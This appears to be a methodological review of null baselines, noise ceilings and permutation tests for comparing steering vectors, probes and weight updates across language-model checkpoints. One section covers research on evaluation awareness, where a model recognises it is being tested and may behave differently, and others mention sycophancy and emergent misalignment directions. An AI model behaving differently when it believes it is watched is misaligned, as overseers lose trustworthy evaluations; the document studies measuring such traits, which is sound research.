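The cosine between two unit vectors that point in random directions in $d$ dimensions has mean 0 and standard deviation $1/\sqrt d$. Rotating the space doesn't change the angle between them, so we can assume that the first is $(1,0,\dots,0)$, which makes the cosine the first coordinate of the second. This coordinate is equally likely to be positive or negative, so its mean is 0. The squares of the second vector's $d$ coordinates add up to 1 and all have the same average, so each averages $1/d$. The standard deviation is therefore 0.031 in the 1,024 dimensions of Qwen3-0.6B and 0.014 at $d = 5{,}120$, a common width for models with about 14 billion parameters. *Relevance Supervision Can Teach Neural Retrievers to Prefer LLM-Generated Text* (2026) gives the exact density, which is proportional to $(1-z^2)^{(d-3)/2}$ for a cosine of $z$ and nearly identical to a normal curve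 at these widths.

*Cross-modal Steering Vectors Exist Across Both Image and Text Generation* (2026) uses this null to compare steering vectors for text with steering vectors for images. It counts a cosine as above the baseline if it exceeds $2/\sqrt d$, or about 0.03 in the models it studies. Roughly one random pair in 44 passes that threshold. Someone who compares many layers and checkpoints will therefore find a few such pairs by luck, and should look at the largest cosine to expect from $m$ comparisons, which is at most about

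$$\sqrt{\frac{2\ln m}{d}} .$$

For 48 layers and 20 pairs of checkpoints, $m = 960$, and the bound is 0.052 at $d = 5{,}120$. If the sign is arbitrary, as it is for singular vectors, the bound uses $2m$ instead of $m$.

The same argument applies to subspace overlap. For two random subspaces of rank $r$, the sum $\lVert U^\top V\rVert_F^2$ has $r^2$ terms, each a squared cosine with average $1/d$. Dividing by $r$ gives an expected overlap of $r/d$. The expected overlap is 0.00078 for rank 4 in 5,120 dimensions but 0.0625 for rank 64 in 1,024 dimensions, so an overlap that would be well above chance at low rank can be due to chance at a higher rank.

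### Unequal variance

Almost any two directions that come from the same model will beat this null, because activations don't spread evenly over all the dimensions. Suppose two vectors $a$ and $b$ come independently from a distribution with mean zero and covariance matrix $\Sigma$, whose eigenvalues are $\lambda_1,\dots,\lambda_d$. In the coordinates of the eigenvectors, $a^\top b=\sum_i a_i b_i$ has variance $\sum_i\lambda_i^2$, while the squared length of each vector averages $\sum_i\lambda_i$. The variance of the cosine is therefore about

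$$\frac{\sum_i\lambda_i^2}{\big(\sum_i\lambda_i\big)^2}=\frac{1}{d_{\text{eff}}},\qquad d_{\text{eff}}=\frac{(\operatorname{tr}\Sigma)^2}{\operatorname{tr}(\Sigma^2)} .$$

*On the distribution of cosine similarity with application to biology* (Smith, Ortmann and colleagues, 2023) derives this result for comparing the effects of drugs on cells. It shows that the variance is smallest when all the eigenvalues are equal, in which case $d_{\text{eff}}=d$. The approximation requires that no single eigenvalue dominates.

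The effective dimension $d_{\text{eff}}$ can be far below $d$. If one direction carries 14% of the total variance, $d_{\text{eff}}$ cannot exceed $1/0.14^2\approx 51$, however wide the model is. At $d_{\text{eff}}=50$ the standard deviation of the cosine is 0.14, so a cosine of 0.3 is about 2 standard deviations from zero, compared with 19 under the random null at $d = 4{,}096$. The largest of 960 comparisons could reach 0.52, compared with 0.05 under the random null.

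In *SteerCheck*, Luo, Liang and Xuan (2026) measured how much the choice of null changes the result. They built a steering vector against sycophancy, the habit of agreeing with the user whatever the facts, in the open model Qwen3-14B. Its cosines with 320 random directions from the whole space had a standard deviation of 0.014, as the formula for 5,120 dimensions predicts. The standard deviation rose to 0.338 when they instead drew 320 random directions from the span of the eight largest principal components of the activations. A vector entirely inside that span would have given $1/\sqrt 8\approx 0.354$, so about 90% of the steering vector's squared length lay in those 8 of the 5,120 dimensions.

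The covariance of the activations is a reasonable choice for $\Sigma$ when the directions are differences of means. If we split prompts into two groups at random, the difference between the group means has covariance $(1/|P|+1/|N|)\,\Sigma$, and the factor in front cancels in $d_{\text{eff}}$. But estimating $\Sigma$ from a small sample limits the result. With 100 prompts, the formula cannot return more than 99, even if the true value is in the thousands. It is safer to compute many cosines between unrelated vectors and take the inverse of their variance, which *Revisiting Cosine Similarity via Normalized ICA-transformed Embeddings* (2024) notes is an estimate of the effective dimension.

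The null may not even be centred on zero. If all the vectors contain a common component $\mu$, Smith and colleagues find that the average cosine between unrelated ones is

$$\frac{\lVert\mu\rVert^2}{\lVert\mu\rVert^2+\operatorname{tr}\Sigma} .$$

If every harmful prompt in a study is longer than its harmless counterpart, every direction the study computes may contain a component for prompt length. If that component makes up 30% of each direction's squared norm, directions for unrelated concepts will have an average cosine similarity of 0.3.

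### Shared training history

Weights have an even larger common component, because every checkpoint contains the base model. If two updates are each 1% as long as $W_0$, and are perpendicular to it and to each other, the cosine between the two sets of raw weights is $1/(1+0.01^2)\approx 0.9999$. If the updates were exactly opposite, it would still be 0.9998. The cosine between raw weights is therefore of little use for telling whether two updates point in the same direction, and subtracting $W_0$ first is the minimum correction.

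Cumulative updates still share every step up to the earlier checkpoint. Suppose training is a pure random walk, in which every step is independent of the others and has the same average squared length $\sigma^2$. The updates at steps $s<t$ have the first $s$ steps in common, so their dot product is about $s\sigma^2$, while their lengths are about $\sigma\sqrt s$ and $\sigma\sqrt t$. Hence

$$\cos(\Delta W_s,\Delta W_t)\approx\frac{s\sigma^2}{\sigma\sqrt s\;\sigma\sqrt t}=\sqrt{\frac st} .$$

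This gives 0.89 between steps 200 and 250, although the walk has no preferred direction, and 0.5 between steps 100 and 400.

In most training runs the step size also shrinks over time, which raises these values. We then replace $s$ and $t$ with the sums of squared step lengths up to each checkpoint. If the step length falls linearly to zero at step 400, the cosine between the updates at steps 200 and 400 is $\sqrt{0.875}\approx 0.94$, compared with 0.71 for steps of constant length. So a run with no preferred direction would also produce a plot in which the cosine with the final update climbs smoothly towards 1.

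Disjoint increments, such as $W_{200}-W_{150}$ and $W_{250}-W_{200}$, have no steps in common, so for a random walk their expected cosine is 0. Their cosine is also much more sensitive to a persistent direction than the cosine between cumulative updates. Suppose each step consists of a constant drift plus a random noise vector ten times as long. The drift raises the cosine between the cumulative updates at steps 200 and 250 from 0.89 to 0.97, and the cosine between the two 50-step increments from 0 to 0.33. In practice the noise in neighbouring increments isn't fully independent, because common optimisers use momentum and a second pass through the data repeats the same examples. Leaving a gap between the increments removes most of the effect of momentum.

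The local cosine is the negative of the cosine between adjacent increments, so by the same reasoning it is 0 on a random walk. For weights that jitter independently around a fixed point $w^*$, let $w_t=w^*+\varepsilon_t$. The two displacements are then $\varepsilon_{t-k}-\varepsilon_t$ and $\varepsilon_{t+k}-\varepsilon_t$. Their dot product averages $\lVert\varepsilon_t\rVert^2$ and their squared lengths average twice that, so the local cosine is about 0.5.

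| Path | Cumulative updates, steps 200 and 250 | Local cosine, $k=50$ |
|---|---|---|
| Straight line | 1 | −1 |
| Random walk with the weak drift described above | 0.97 | −0.33 |
| Random walk | 0.89 | 0 |
| Independent jitter around a distant fixed point | close to 1 | 0.5 |

Many runs probably lie between the last two rows, with the weights wandering randomly while the loss pulls them back towards a minimum. Once this process settles, the local cosine is $(1-\rho_k)/2$, where $\rho_k$ is the correlation between weights $k$ steps apart. If the pull removes a tenth of the distance to the minimum at every step, the local cosine is 0.20 for $k=5$ and 0.50 for $k=50$, so it depends heavily on the window even though the process is the same. Researchers disagree about what peaks in the local cosine mean for emergent misalignment, and a peak of 0.2 or even 0.5 can occur without a systematic change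 in the direction of training.

### Principal components of a random walk

Another common practice is to run a principal component analysis on all the checkpoints of a run. If the first component explains most of the variance, it is tempting to conclude that training followed essentially one direction. Antognini and Sohl-Dickstein (2018), in *PCA of high dimensional random walks with comparison to neural network training*, worked out what a random walk would give. After centring, the $k$-th eigenvalue for $n$ saved points is

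$$\lambda_k=\frac{1}{2\,[1-\cos(\pi k/n)]}\approx\frac{n^2}{\pi^2k^2} .$$

These values sum to about $n^2/6$, so the $k$-th component explains a share of $6/(\pi^2k^2)$. (The paper prints $n(n+1)/2$ for the sum, which applies to the path before centring, but its final formula is correct.) The first component of a walk with no direction therefore explains 61% of the variance, and the first two explain 76%. With only ten checkpoints, the first component explains 62% under the exact formula.

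A random walk can also look like a model steadily acquiring a trait. Its projection onto the first principal component follows half a period of a cosine wave, moving from one end to the other without reversing. Plotting one component against another gives smooth Lissajous curves. Antognini and Sohl-Dickstein confirmed this with a walk of 1,000 steps in 10,000 dimensions, and found that long walks with momentum approach the same shares of variance for each component.

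They also analysed real training runs. For ResNet-50, an image classifier with about 25 million parameters, the shares of variance resembled those of a random walk, except that the first component's share was much larger, especially late in training. They interpret this as a random walk with a strong drift. The method can therefore detect a persistent direction, provided that the first component explains clearly more than 61% of the variance. In a linear model trained on small images, by contrast, the components after the first had flattened out by the middle of training, as they do for a random walk that a force pulls back towards a minimum.

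### Estimation error and the noise ceiling

These nulls help to decide whether a similarity is too high to be due to chance. Estimation error can make a similarity misleadingly low, because two estimates of an unchanged direction can have a low cosine when the data are limited.

Suppose the direction a team computes at one checkpoint is $\hat v_s=v_s+n_s$, where $v_s$ is the vector that unlimited prompts would give and $n_s$ is the error. In many dimensions the error is nearly perpendicular to $v_s$, so it adds to the length without adding to the agreement. Define the reliability as

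$$r_s=\frac{\lVert v_s\rVert^2}{\lVert v_s\rVert^2+\lVert n_s\rVert^2} .$$

If the errors at checkpoints $s$ and $t$ are independent, then $\hat v_s^\top\hat v_t\approx v_s^\top v_t$, and dividing by the two lengths gives

$$\cos(\hat v_s,\hat v_t)\approx\cos(v_s,v_t)\,\sqrt{r_sr_t} .$$

The factor $\sqrt{r_sr_t}$ is the noise ceiling, the highest average cosine possible given estimation error. Researchers can measure the reliability $r$ at one checkpoint by randomly splitting the prompts in half and computing the direction on each half. The true cosine is then 1, so the cosine between the two computed directions estimates $r$.

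Jalal-Kamali (2026), in *From Behavior to Mechanism*, gave Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct 100 requests that mildly conflicted with its trained values. On 42 of them, the model asked a clarifying question or otherwise put off answering. Jalal-Kamali split the requests into halves of 50 and computed a direction for this behaviour on each half. The two directions had a cosine of 0.82 when computed as differences of means, but only 0.29 when computed by ridge regression, a linear fit with a penalty on large weights. Yet the two methods were about equally good at separating the requests in the other half, with AUROCs of 0.96 and 0.91 for ridge and 0.89 and 0.96 for the difference of means.

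Both halves used the same model, so estimation error alone lowered the cosine to 0.29. With 50 examples in 8,192 dimensions, very different weight vectors can sort the examples equally well, and small differences in the data can change which one a regression finds. Someone who computed the ridge direction at two checkpoints, using 50 new requests for each, could conclude that training had rotated it by 73 degrees even if it hadn't changed.

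Using all 100 requests would halve the squared length of the error, which raises a reliability of $r$ to $2r/(1+r)$. Reliability would rise from 0.82 to 0.90 for the difference of means, and from 0.29 to 0.45 for ridge regression if its error shrinks at the same rate. The difference of means would need about 210 requests to reach 0.95.

The ceiling can also differ between concepts within a study. *Cross-modal Steering Vectors Exist Across Both Image and Text Generation* reports split-half cosines of at least 0.91 for most steering vectors, but between 0.45 and 0.84 for the image vectors for emotion and spatial position in two of the models. With reliabilities of 0.91 for text and 0.45 for images, the cosine between the two should be at most 0.64. A lower similarity for emotion than for other concepts may therefore reflect noisier estimates.

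If the prompts come in contrasting pairs, the agreement between pairs gives a rough idea of reliability in advance. *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models* (2026) takes the cosine of each pair's activation difference with the steering vector and averages over pairs. Call this average $a$. If the pairs vary independently around a common vector, the mean over $n$ pairs has a reliability of about

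$$r\approx\frac{na^2}{na^2+1-a^2} .$$

With $a=0.2$ and 100 pairs, $r$ is 0.81, so pairs that individually hardly agree with the steering vector can still determine it well together. However, the measured $a$ is slightly too high because each pair contributes to the mean it is compared with. For 100 pairs of pure noise, the measured $a$ would be about 0.1 instead of 0.

Dividing an observed cosine by the noise ceiling gives an estimate of the true cosine. If the observed value is 0.40 and the two reliabilities are 0.82 and 0.78, the estimate is $0.40/0.80=0.50$. The correction is unstable when reliability is low. Dividing by 0.29, for example, more than triples any error in the observed cosine, and the estimate can exceed 1. The correction also accounts only for the choice of prompts within the set. If all the prompts come from the same few templates, both halves share the templates' peculiarities,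 and the split-half cosine will overstate the reliability.

### Reusing the same prompts

Most studies use the same prompts at every checkpoint, and then the errors are not independent. If a harmful prompt happens to mention chemistry, its activation will contain something about chemistry at step 100 and again at step 400. Let $\rho$ be the cosine between the two error vectors, and suppose both checkpoints have the same reliability $r$. The observed cosine is then a weighted average:

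$$\cos(\hat v_s,\hat v_t)\approx r\cos(v_s,v_t)+(1-r)\,\rho .$$

With $r=0.5$ and $\rho=0.9$, two checkpoints whose true directions are perpendicular have an observed cosine of 0.45 with shared prompts. If the true cosine is 0.6, the observed cosine is too high with shared prompts (0.75) and too low with separate ones (0.30). The shared-prompt value exceeds the noise ceiling of 0.5 because that ceiling assumes independent errors.

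A team can avoid comparing directions estimated from the same prompts by dividing the prompts into halves $A$ and $B$, then comparing the direction from $A$ at one checkpoint with the direction from $B$ at the other. Averaging the two possible pairings uses all the data, and dividing the average by the ceiling from the split-half cosines corrects for the noise. Reusing the prompts is still the right choice for some purposes, such as checking whether a deployed probe's vector, errors included, would come out the same today.

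*Cosine metric as a structural economic similarity measure* (2026), which compares the coefficients of economic models, derives a standard error for the cosine between two estimated vectors. The formula includes the covariance between the vectors' errors, and omitting it when both checkpoints use the same prompts would give the wrong interval. But the derivation assumes far more observations than coordinates. With 400 prompts in 1,024 dimensions, the estimated cosine can be systematically too low, so an interval centred on it could be narrow and still miss the true value.

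### Shuffled labels

For a more demanding null, the team keeps the prompts, the model and the recipe fixed and randomly permutes the labels, which breaks only their link to the prompts. The team then computes a direction from the permuted labels and repeats the process many times. These directions reflect the uneven variance of the activations, so the team doesn't need to estimate $d_{\text{eff}}$.

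When comparing checkpoints, the team can use a fresh permutation at each one or the same permutation at both. With fresh permutations, the two shuffled directions are nearly unrelated, and their cosines scatter around 0 with a standard deviation of roughly $1/\sqrt{d_{\text{eff}}}$. Beating this null means that the two real directions have something in common. With the same permutation, the shuffled directions contrast the same arbitrary groups of prompts at both checkpoints, and their cosine is about $\rho$. By the weighted average above, the real direction's observed cosine exceeds $\rho$ exactly when its true cosine does. So beating this null means that the concept's direction persisted better than an arbitrary contrast between the same prompts, and noisy estimates don't bias the comparison. If $\rho=0.9$, an observed cosine of 0.75 would easily beat the first null but not the second.

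Shuffling labels can still produce a direction close to the real one. When prompts come in pairs, the natural shuffle randomly swaps the labels within each pair, and each swap flips the sign of that pair's activation difference $d_i$. Luo and colleagues found that the cosines between the shuffled directions and the real one had a standard deviation of 0.577, with a quarter above 0.5 and one in twenty above 0.87. They had expected the flips to remove the concept.

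An extreme case shows why. If every pair had the same difference $d$, the average after random flips would be a short multiple of $d$. Normalising it to unit length would restore $d$ or $-d$ in full. In general, with $u$ the real unit direction, the standard deviation of the cosine is about

$$A=\frac{\sqrt{\operatorname{mean}_i\,(d_i^\top u)^2}}{\sqrt{\operatorname{mean}_i\,\lVert d_i\rVert^2}} .$$

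The numerator measures how far the individual differences extend along $u$, and the denominator their total length. Random flips shrink both parts of the average by the same factor $\sqrt n$, so collecting more pairs doesn't help. In Qwen3-14B, $A$ was 0.606, close to the measured 0.577. Luo and colleagues repeated the calculation for 21 combinations of behaviour, model and layer, using models from two related Qwen series, and the standard deviation was never below 0.44.

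Luo and colleagues stress that the test remains valid even when many shuffled directions nearly coincide with the real one. If the labels were interchangeable, the real direction would look like one more shuffled direction, and the test would rarely reject by mistake. But the test loses power, because those shuffled directions will persist whenever the real one does, so a persistent direction will not stand out. The researchers therefore recommend publishing $A$ and the distribution of cosines between the shuffled and real directions. Flipping exactly half of the signs also helps because the average difference then cancels, although any alignment that comes from differences between pairs remains.

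The number of shuffles, $B$, also limits how small the p-value can be, with a minimum of $1/(B+1)$. *How Far Can You Steer?* (2026) compares steering vectors with shuffled-label directions but draws only 20 directions for each null, so the p-value for a single comparison cannot be below 0.048. Luo and colleagues increased their draws from 100 to 320 because they were testing three nulls at the 1% level, and with 100 draws the smallest possible corrected p-value was 0.03.

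A probe may beat shuffled labels partly because it detects properties of the prompts. Jalal-Kamali reran a probe's whole training procedure 200 times per layer with shuffled labels, and from layer 16 onwards the real accuracy beat every one of those runs. The best layer reached a balanced accuracy of 0.87. But the same kind of probe reached 0.72 on a one-billion-parameter model that had not produced the responses, so part of what the probe found was evidently in the prompts themselves, probably their ambiguity. Shuffling breaks the labels' link to the prompts' wording as well as to everything else, so the test cannot show whether a probe relies on wording. A direction that tracks wording might persist through training simply because the prompts stay the same.

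### Unrelated concepts and other fine-tunes

Researchers can test whether persistence is specific to one concept by applying the same procedure to other concepts. In *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace*, Nadaf (2026) did this for different subject areas in one model, Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct, and the lesson also applies to checkpoints.

The model read identical responses after two system prompts, one describing the speaker as dangerously reckless and the other as carefully cautious. From the differences in activations, Nadaf computed a rank-4 "persona" subspace for each of four subject areas. The subspaces' average overlap was 0.513, which is 657 times the 0.00078 expected for random subspaces. The six pairs ranged from 0.479 to 0.545, so no single pair produced the result. Nadaf then used the same method and number of variants to build subspaces for style, such as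 formal versus casual writing, and these overlapped by 0.801.

The factor of 657 is therefore good evidence that the persona subspaces share something, but poor evidence that the sharing is special to personas. Nadaf replies that the comparison is unfair to personas, because formality looks nearly the same in medicine and in code. A better question, in Nadaf's view, is whether the shared persona subspace lies inside the shared style subspace. The overlap between these two, at rank 8, was 0.182, so about 82% of the persona subspace lay outside. With a subspace for topic it was 0.097. This is a fair answer to the worry that "persona" is just style under another name. Still, 0.182 is more than 100 times the random value of 0.0016. Measured against random subspaces, almost everything in this model is related to everything else, and the informative comparisons are those between one concept and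 another. (Nadaf also has separate evidence from interventions on the persona subspace.)

In the same study, Nadaf also tested a weight direction, the weight change that would most increase the model's preference for misaligned answers. Nadaf took its cosine with the first step of fine-tuning on several datasets. Insecure code gave 0.0192, thousands of times more than the 0.0000029 for a random direction. However, harmless chat gave 0.0233, and insecure code with the link between prompt and answer broken gave 0.0316. Apparently any step that comes from real text has a positive cosine with this direction. Nadaf therefore relies on a narrower comparison, between insecure code and the same code presented as teaching material, where the insecure version had the higher value in 69% of prompt groups.

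Some directions have no labels to shuffle, such as the average shift in activations from a base model to a fine-tuned one, so the natural control is a different fine-tune. *Consistency Training Along the Transformer Stack* (Gautam, Shah and colleagues, 2026) studies four methods that train a model to respond the same way with and without a misleading framing. It compares each method's average shift on 300 identical prompts with a random vector of the same length and with the shift from ordinary instruction tuning. Three of the methods had similar shifts, with a linear relation between two parts of the network that the ordinary fine-tune lacked. With only the random vector as a control, this pattern could have been an effect of any fine-tuning. For checkpoints, the equivalent control is to fine-tune the same base model on unrelated data, save it at the same steps, and measure how stable its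 shift is.

### Adapters from separate runs

Comparing weight directions between runs requires a separate reference value. In *Mostly Reading*, Pulici, Chu and colleagues (2026) trained 150 LoRA adapters of rank 8 on Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, each on a different Wikipedia article. For each pair of adapters, they averaged the cosine between the products $BA$ over the model's matrices. The mean across all 11,175 pairs was 0.0066, and every pair's average was between 0.004 and 0.013.

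For two random updates to a 4,096 by 4,096 matrix, the cosine has a standard deviation of $1/4096\approx 0.00024$. The adapters' cosine of 0.0066 is 27 standard deviations from zero, so they clearly have something in common, even though they are almost perpendicular. A reader who judged the cosine only on the usual scale from 0 to 1 might conclude that each adapter had learned something entirely different.

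Pulici and colleagues show that the updates of two LoRA adapters can be nearly orthogonal even when both adapters receive the same gradient. LoRA training starts with $B=0$ and a random $A$. If the full gradient is $G$, the first step sets $B$ to a multiple of $GA^\top$, so the product $BA$ is a multiple of $GA^\top A$. In effect, the adapter keeps only the part of $G$ that acts on a random $r$-dimensional subspace of the inputs, and a second adapter with its own random $A$ keeps a different part. The expected cosine between their updates is therefore $r/d_{\text{in}}$, the expected overlap of two random subspaces. Averaged over the matrices in this model, this is 0.0018. The observed cosine of 0.0066 is nearly four times as high, which Pulici and colleagues take as a sign that training moved the $A$ matrices towards common input directions.

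The tiny cosines were also structured by field. On average, 71% of an adapter's six nearest neighbours in weight space came from its own field, such as law or biology, compared with 16% expected by chance.

Two checkpoints of a single run share the same initial $A$, which changes the null distribution again. As long as $A$ has barely moved, unrelated increments can differ only in $B$, which has $4{,}096\times 8=32{,}768$ entries for a matrix of this size. Their cosines then have a standard deviation of about 0.0055, more than 20 times the value for separate random adapters, so a cosine of 0.0066 between two increments of one run could easily arise by chance.

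## Observations of activation directions across checkpoints

The simplest way to test whether a direction has moved is to extract it again at a later checkpoint, using the same prompts and method, and compute the cosine similarity between the two directions. Published values range from 0.17 to above 0.998. To interpret them, we need to know how much the rest of the model's activations moved over the same period.

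### Evaluation awareness in Olmo 3

A model has evaluation awareness when it recognises that it is being tested, and it may then behave differently than it would in ordinary use. Heidari, Memarian and Rabusseau (2026), in *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models*, looked for a direction that represents evaluation awareness in six open models. Two of these were the 7- and 32-billion-parameter versions of Olmo 3, whose intermediate stages are public, so the researchers could repeat the measurement on four stages of each: the pretrained base model, the model after supervised fine-tuning (SFT) on example answers, the model after direct preference optimisation (DPO) on pairs of better and worse answers, and the final Think model, which reasons at length before answering.

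The direction was a difference of means over 16 pairs of prompts, measured at the last token. Both prompts in a pair set the same task, but one presented it as a real user's request and the other as a test. To check the direction, Heidari and colleagues used it to separate 100 real user conversations from 100 prompts in MASK, a benchmark for honesty. In both the 7B and 32B models, the AUROC rose after SFT and then stayed roughly level. The direction also changed mainly between the base model and SFT. The cosine between the base model's direction and any later one was only 0.72 in the 7B model and 0.83 in the 32B model, while the cosines among the SFT, DPO and Think directions were all at least 0.998.

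Would an unrelated direction have scored as high as 0.998? The random directions that Heidari and colleagues drew were controls for the AUROC and for the link between probe scores and behaviour, and they don't bear on this. But the cosine itself suggests an answer. Every stage used the same 16 pairs, so the observed value is a weighted average, $r\cos(v_s,v_t)+(1-r)\rho$, where $r$ is the reliability of the estimate and $\rho$ is the cosine between the errors at the two stages. Since the true cosine cannot exceed 1, an observed value of at least 0.998 requires

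$$\rho \;\ge\; 1-\frac{0.002}{1-r}.$$

At a reliability of 0.8, $\rho$ must be at least 0.99. $\rho$ could be below 0.9 only if the reliability exceeded 0.98. With 16 pairs, this would require each pair's activation difference to have a cosine of about 0.87 with the average difference, which is possible for such closely matched prompts. If the reliability was lower, the accidental features of these 16 pairs persisted almost as well as the concept did, and an arbitrary contrast between the same prompts would also have had a cosine near 0.99 between checkpoints. It seems most likely that DPO and the reasoning training hardly changed how the model represents these prompts, so the result is weak evidence that evaluation awareness in particular is stable.

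The drop between the base model and SFT is harder to dismiss, since 0.72 corresponds to an angle of 44 degrees. The prompt format may explain some of it. Heidari and colleagues read the activation after applying each model's chat template, the markup that separates the user's text from the model's, and models learn to respond to this markup during SFT.

Heidari and colleagues also repeated a steering experiment at each stage. GPT-5.4 scored each response from 0 to 3 for signs that the model thought it was under evaluation. In the 7B model, the maximum increase from steering grew from stage to stage, reaching about 0.7 points in the Think model. In the 32B model, it was largest in the base model, smaller after SFT and DPO, and larger again in the Think model, at about 0.2 points. (They write in the abstract that steering effects grow at every stage, but their own description of the 32B results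 contradicts this.) So the effect of steering changed between stages whose directions were less than 4 degrees apart. Without steering, the share of the 32B model's responses with any sign of awareness also rose, from 3.8% after DPO to 6.1% in the Think model.

These scores depend heavily on the judge's instructions. A second judge, with looser instructions and a scale from 0 to 100, gave positive scores to 57 to 67% of unsteered responses from the post-trained Olmo models, while the first judge gave positive scores to 3 to 6%. In most of the extra cases, the model was reasoning about a role the prompt had assigned it. Only the first judge scored the steered responses, so we don't know whether the steering results would hold under other instructions.

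### Harmfulness over the whole of training

In an exploratory report, Maruyama and Pace tracked harmfulness directions through 39 checkpoints of Olmo 3 7B, from the random initial weights to the Instruct model, which comes after SFT and DPO. For each of seven categories of harm, such as privacy violation and financial crime, they took the mean activation on 1,000 prompts and subtracted the mean activation on harmless instructions. They computed all directions at layer 15, where a general harmfulness direction had the highest AUROC in the Instruct model.

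They then compared every checkpoint with every other and displayed the cosines as a heat map. The heat map shows three blocks of similar directions: early and middle pretraining, late pretraining up to the base model, and post-training. In every category of harm, the largest single shift is between the base model and SFT, after which the direction hardly moves. Heidari and colleagues found the same pattern with a different concept, different prompts and a different final model. This agreement supports the suspicion that a high cosine between post-training stages is normal for Olmo 3, although a heat map allows only a qualitative comparison.

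The blocks within pretraining are less certain. Checkpoints that are closer together in training always have more similar directions, but undirected drift would produce this too. If the changes to a direction accumulate like a random walk, the cosine between step $s$ and a later step $t$ is about $\sqrt{s/t}$. With checkpoints every 100,000 steps, the cosine between neighbours would rise from 0.71 (steps 100,000 and 200,000) to 0.94 (steps 800,000 and 900,000), so the late checkpoints would form a tight block even without a distinct phase of training. Maruyama and Pace point out that the boundaries fall inside groups of evenly spaced checkpoints, so uneven spacing can't have created them. A random walk would still make neighbouring checkpoints more similar over training, but only gradually, so the evidence for a phase is the sharpness of its boundary.

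All seven categories changed at nearly the same times, and Maruyama and Pace conclude that training reshapes the whole representation instead of developing each concept separately. The categories changed together partly because of the method. Each direction is computed by subtracting the mean activation on harmless prompts from the same dataset, so all seven directions contain whatever distinguishes that dataset from the harmful one, including style. The class means are better evidence for their conclusion because they are measured without subtracting one class from another. The mean activation on harmless prompts jumps at the same checkpoints as the means on harmful prompts.

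The classification results show how easily a direction can reflect wording. The AUROC on held-out prompts was already very high with random initial weights. An untrained network still passes on information about which tokens a prompt contains, and this was evidently enough to classify the prompts. Maruyama and Pace had a language model reword the test prompts, which lowered the early AUROC to about 0.6 to 0.8 in some categories but left it near the maximum for violence and privacy. They got more sensible results from an existing dataset that pairs harmful requests with harmless versions of the same structure, where the AUROC was near chance at initialisation and rose during training. When the harmless versions were also rephrased, the early AUROC was high again, presumably because the two sets again differed in style.

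Each of these tests used a direction from the checkpoint being tested, so they measure decodability. They also matter for interpreting the cosine similarities, because some of a direction's apparent stability may come from using prompts with the same vocabulary at every checkpoint.

In a steering check, Maruyama and Pace applied old directions to a later model. They added directions from six checkpoints, one at a time, to the Instruct model's activations at strengths between −2 and 2, and had a language model count refusals and incoherent answers. Without steering, the Instruct model refused about 31% of a balanced mix of harmful and harmless questions. The earliest directions made its answers incoherent, and even when rescaled to the size of the activations, they did not reliably control refusal. Directions from step 100,000 onwards had modest but predictable effects, while directions from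 SFT onwards raised refusals sharply at small strengths.

The early directions are a partial control. They came from the same prompts and procedure, but from a model that had not yet learned much, so their failure makes it less likely that the prompts' wording alone explains why the later directions work. Steering towards harmfulness sometimes raised refusals close to 100%, but steering away from it lowered them only modestly. Maruyama and Pace note that models represent harmfulness and refusal separately, so refusal is only a proxy for the concept they extracted.

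### Similar activations, different sparse features

Researchers sometimes compare activations before and after training instead of concept directions. Chopra (2026), in *A Mechanistic Investigation of Supervised Fine Tuning*, did this for Gemma 3 1B, an open, instruction-tuned model from Google. Chopra fine-tuned all its weights on one of four tasks at a time: logical inference, school mathematics, refusing harmful requests, and calling software tools. Every 400 training examples, Chopra ran up to 100 held-out texts through the model, computed the cosine between each token's activation and its activation before fine-tuning, and averaged the results.

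Chopra also passed the activations through a sparse autoencoder, a separate network that rewrites an activation as a combination of a few features from a large dictionary. Google had trained the autoencoder on the original model, and Chopra kept it frozen. The activations appeared to barely change, but the sparse features changed a lot. The table gives the cosines for the inference task, with a dictionary of 262,144 features.

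| Layer | Activations, 400 examples | Activations, 2,000 examples | Sparse features, 400 examples | Sparse features, 2,000 examples |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 7 | 0.997 | 0.996 | 0.909 | 0.874 |
| 13 | 0.993 | 0.992 | 0.924 | 0.830 |
| 22 | 0.971 | 0.960 | 0.740 | 0.557 |

The formula for the features explains how both can be true:

$$z=\operatorname{JumpReLU}_\tau\big((h-b_{\text{dec}})W_{\text{enc}}+b_{\text{enc}}\big).$$

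One cause is that the encoder first subtracts a fixed vector $b_{\text{dec}}$ from the activation $h$. Like centring, this can remove a large shared component that keeps the cosine between activations high.

Suppose a share $s$ of the squared length is a common component that stays fixed, and the rest, perpendicular to it, has a cosine of $c$ with its earlier value. If the lengths don't change, the overall cosine is

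$$s+(1-s)\,c .$$

With $s=0.9$ and $c=0.6$, this is 0.96, so the observed 0.960 is consistent with a large change in the part of the activation that differs between texts.

The second cause is the threshold. JumpReLU sets a feature to zero unless its value exceeds a learned threshold $\tau$. If the threshold is 1 and two features change from $(1.05, 1.05)$ to $(1.05, 0.95)$, the second one switches off. The cosine similarity between the old and new vectors is 0.999 before the threshold is applied and 0.71 after. A tiny change can therefore have a large effect on the sparse features if many of them are close to their thresholds.

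Chopra interprets the falling cosine as evidence that fine-tuning rewrites narrow, meaningful parts of the representation. That may be right, but a threshold would also amplify meaningless changes. A useful baseline would be the drop in feature similarity after adding random vectors, equal in length to the real changes, to the original activations.

High cosines between activations are weak evidence that concept directions are stable. A difference of means cancels whatever the two sets of prompts have in common, much as the encoder's subtraction does, so a direction could turn by 50 degrees while the cosine between the activations stays above 0.96.

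### A large turn after reinforcement learning

Nabi's study of Qwen3-0.6B is a possible case. The cosine between the directions before and after GRPO averaged 0.453 across layers. It was high in the first layers, fell to 0.17 around layer 15, and partly recovered in the last layers. Probes trained separately on the two models gave almost the same average, 0.445. The best layer still classified 99.5% of the prompts correctly after GRPO, compared with 99.75% before.

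These numbers allow a rough estimate of how well the old vector would have worked on the new model. If the activations within each class are normally distributed with the same variance in every direction, an accuracy of 99.5% implies that the class means are about 5.2 standard deviations apart. Along a vector whose cosine with the best direction is $c$, the separation is $c$ times as large. At the average cosine of 0.453, this gives 2.3 standard deviations and an AUROC of about 0.95. At the lowest cosine, 0.17, the AUROC would be about 0.74. The true values could be quite different, because real activations vary much more in some directions than in others. Still, a cosine of 0.45 does not imply that a frozen probe would have failed.

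Nabi did not compute a noise ceiling. Under the same assumption, a difference of means over 200 prompts per class in 1,024 dimensions has a reliability of about 0.72, so estimation error alone probably didn't lower the cosine to 0.45. The probe results are more doubtful, because regression can give very different vectors on two samples from one model. However, Nabi used the same prompts for both checkpoints, which tends to make the errors similar and raise the cosine.

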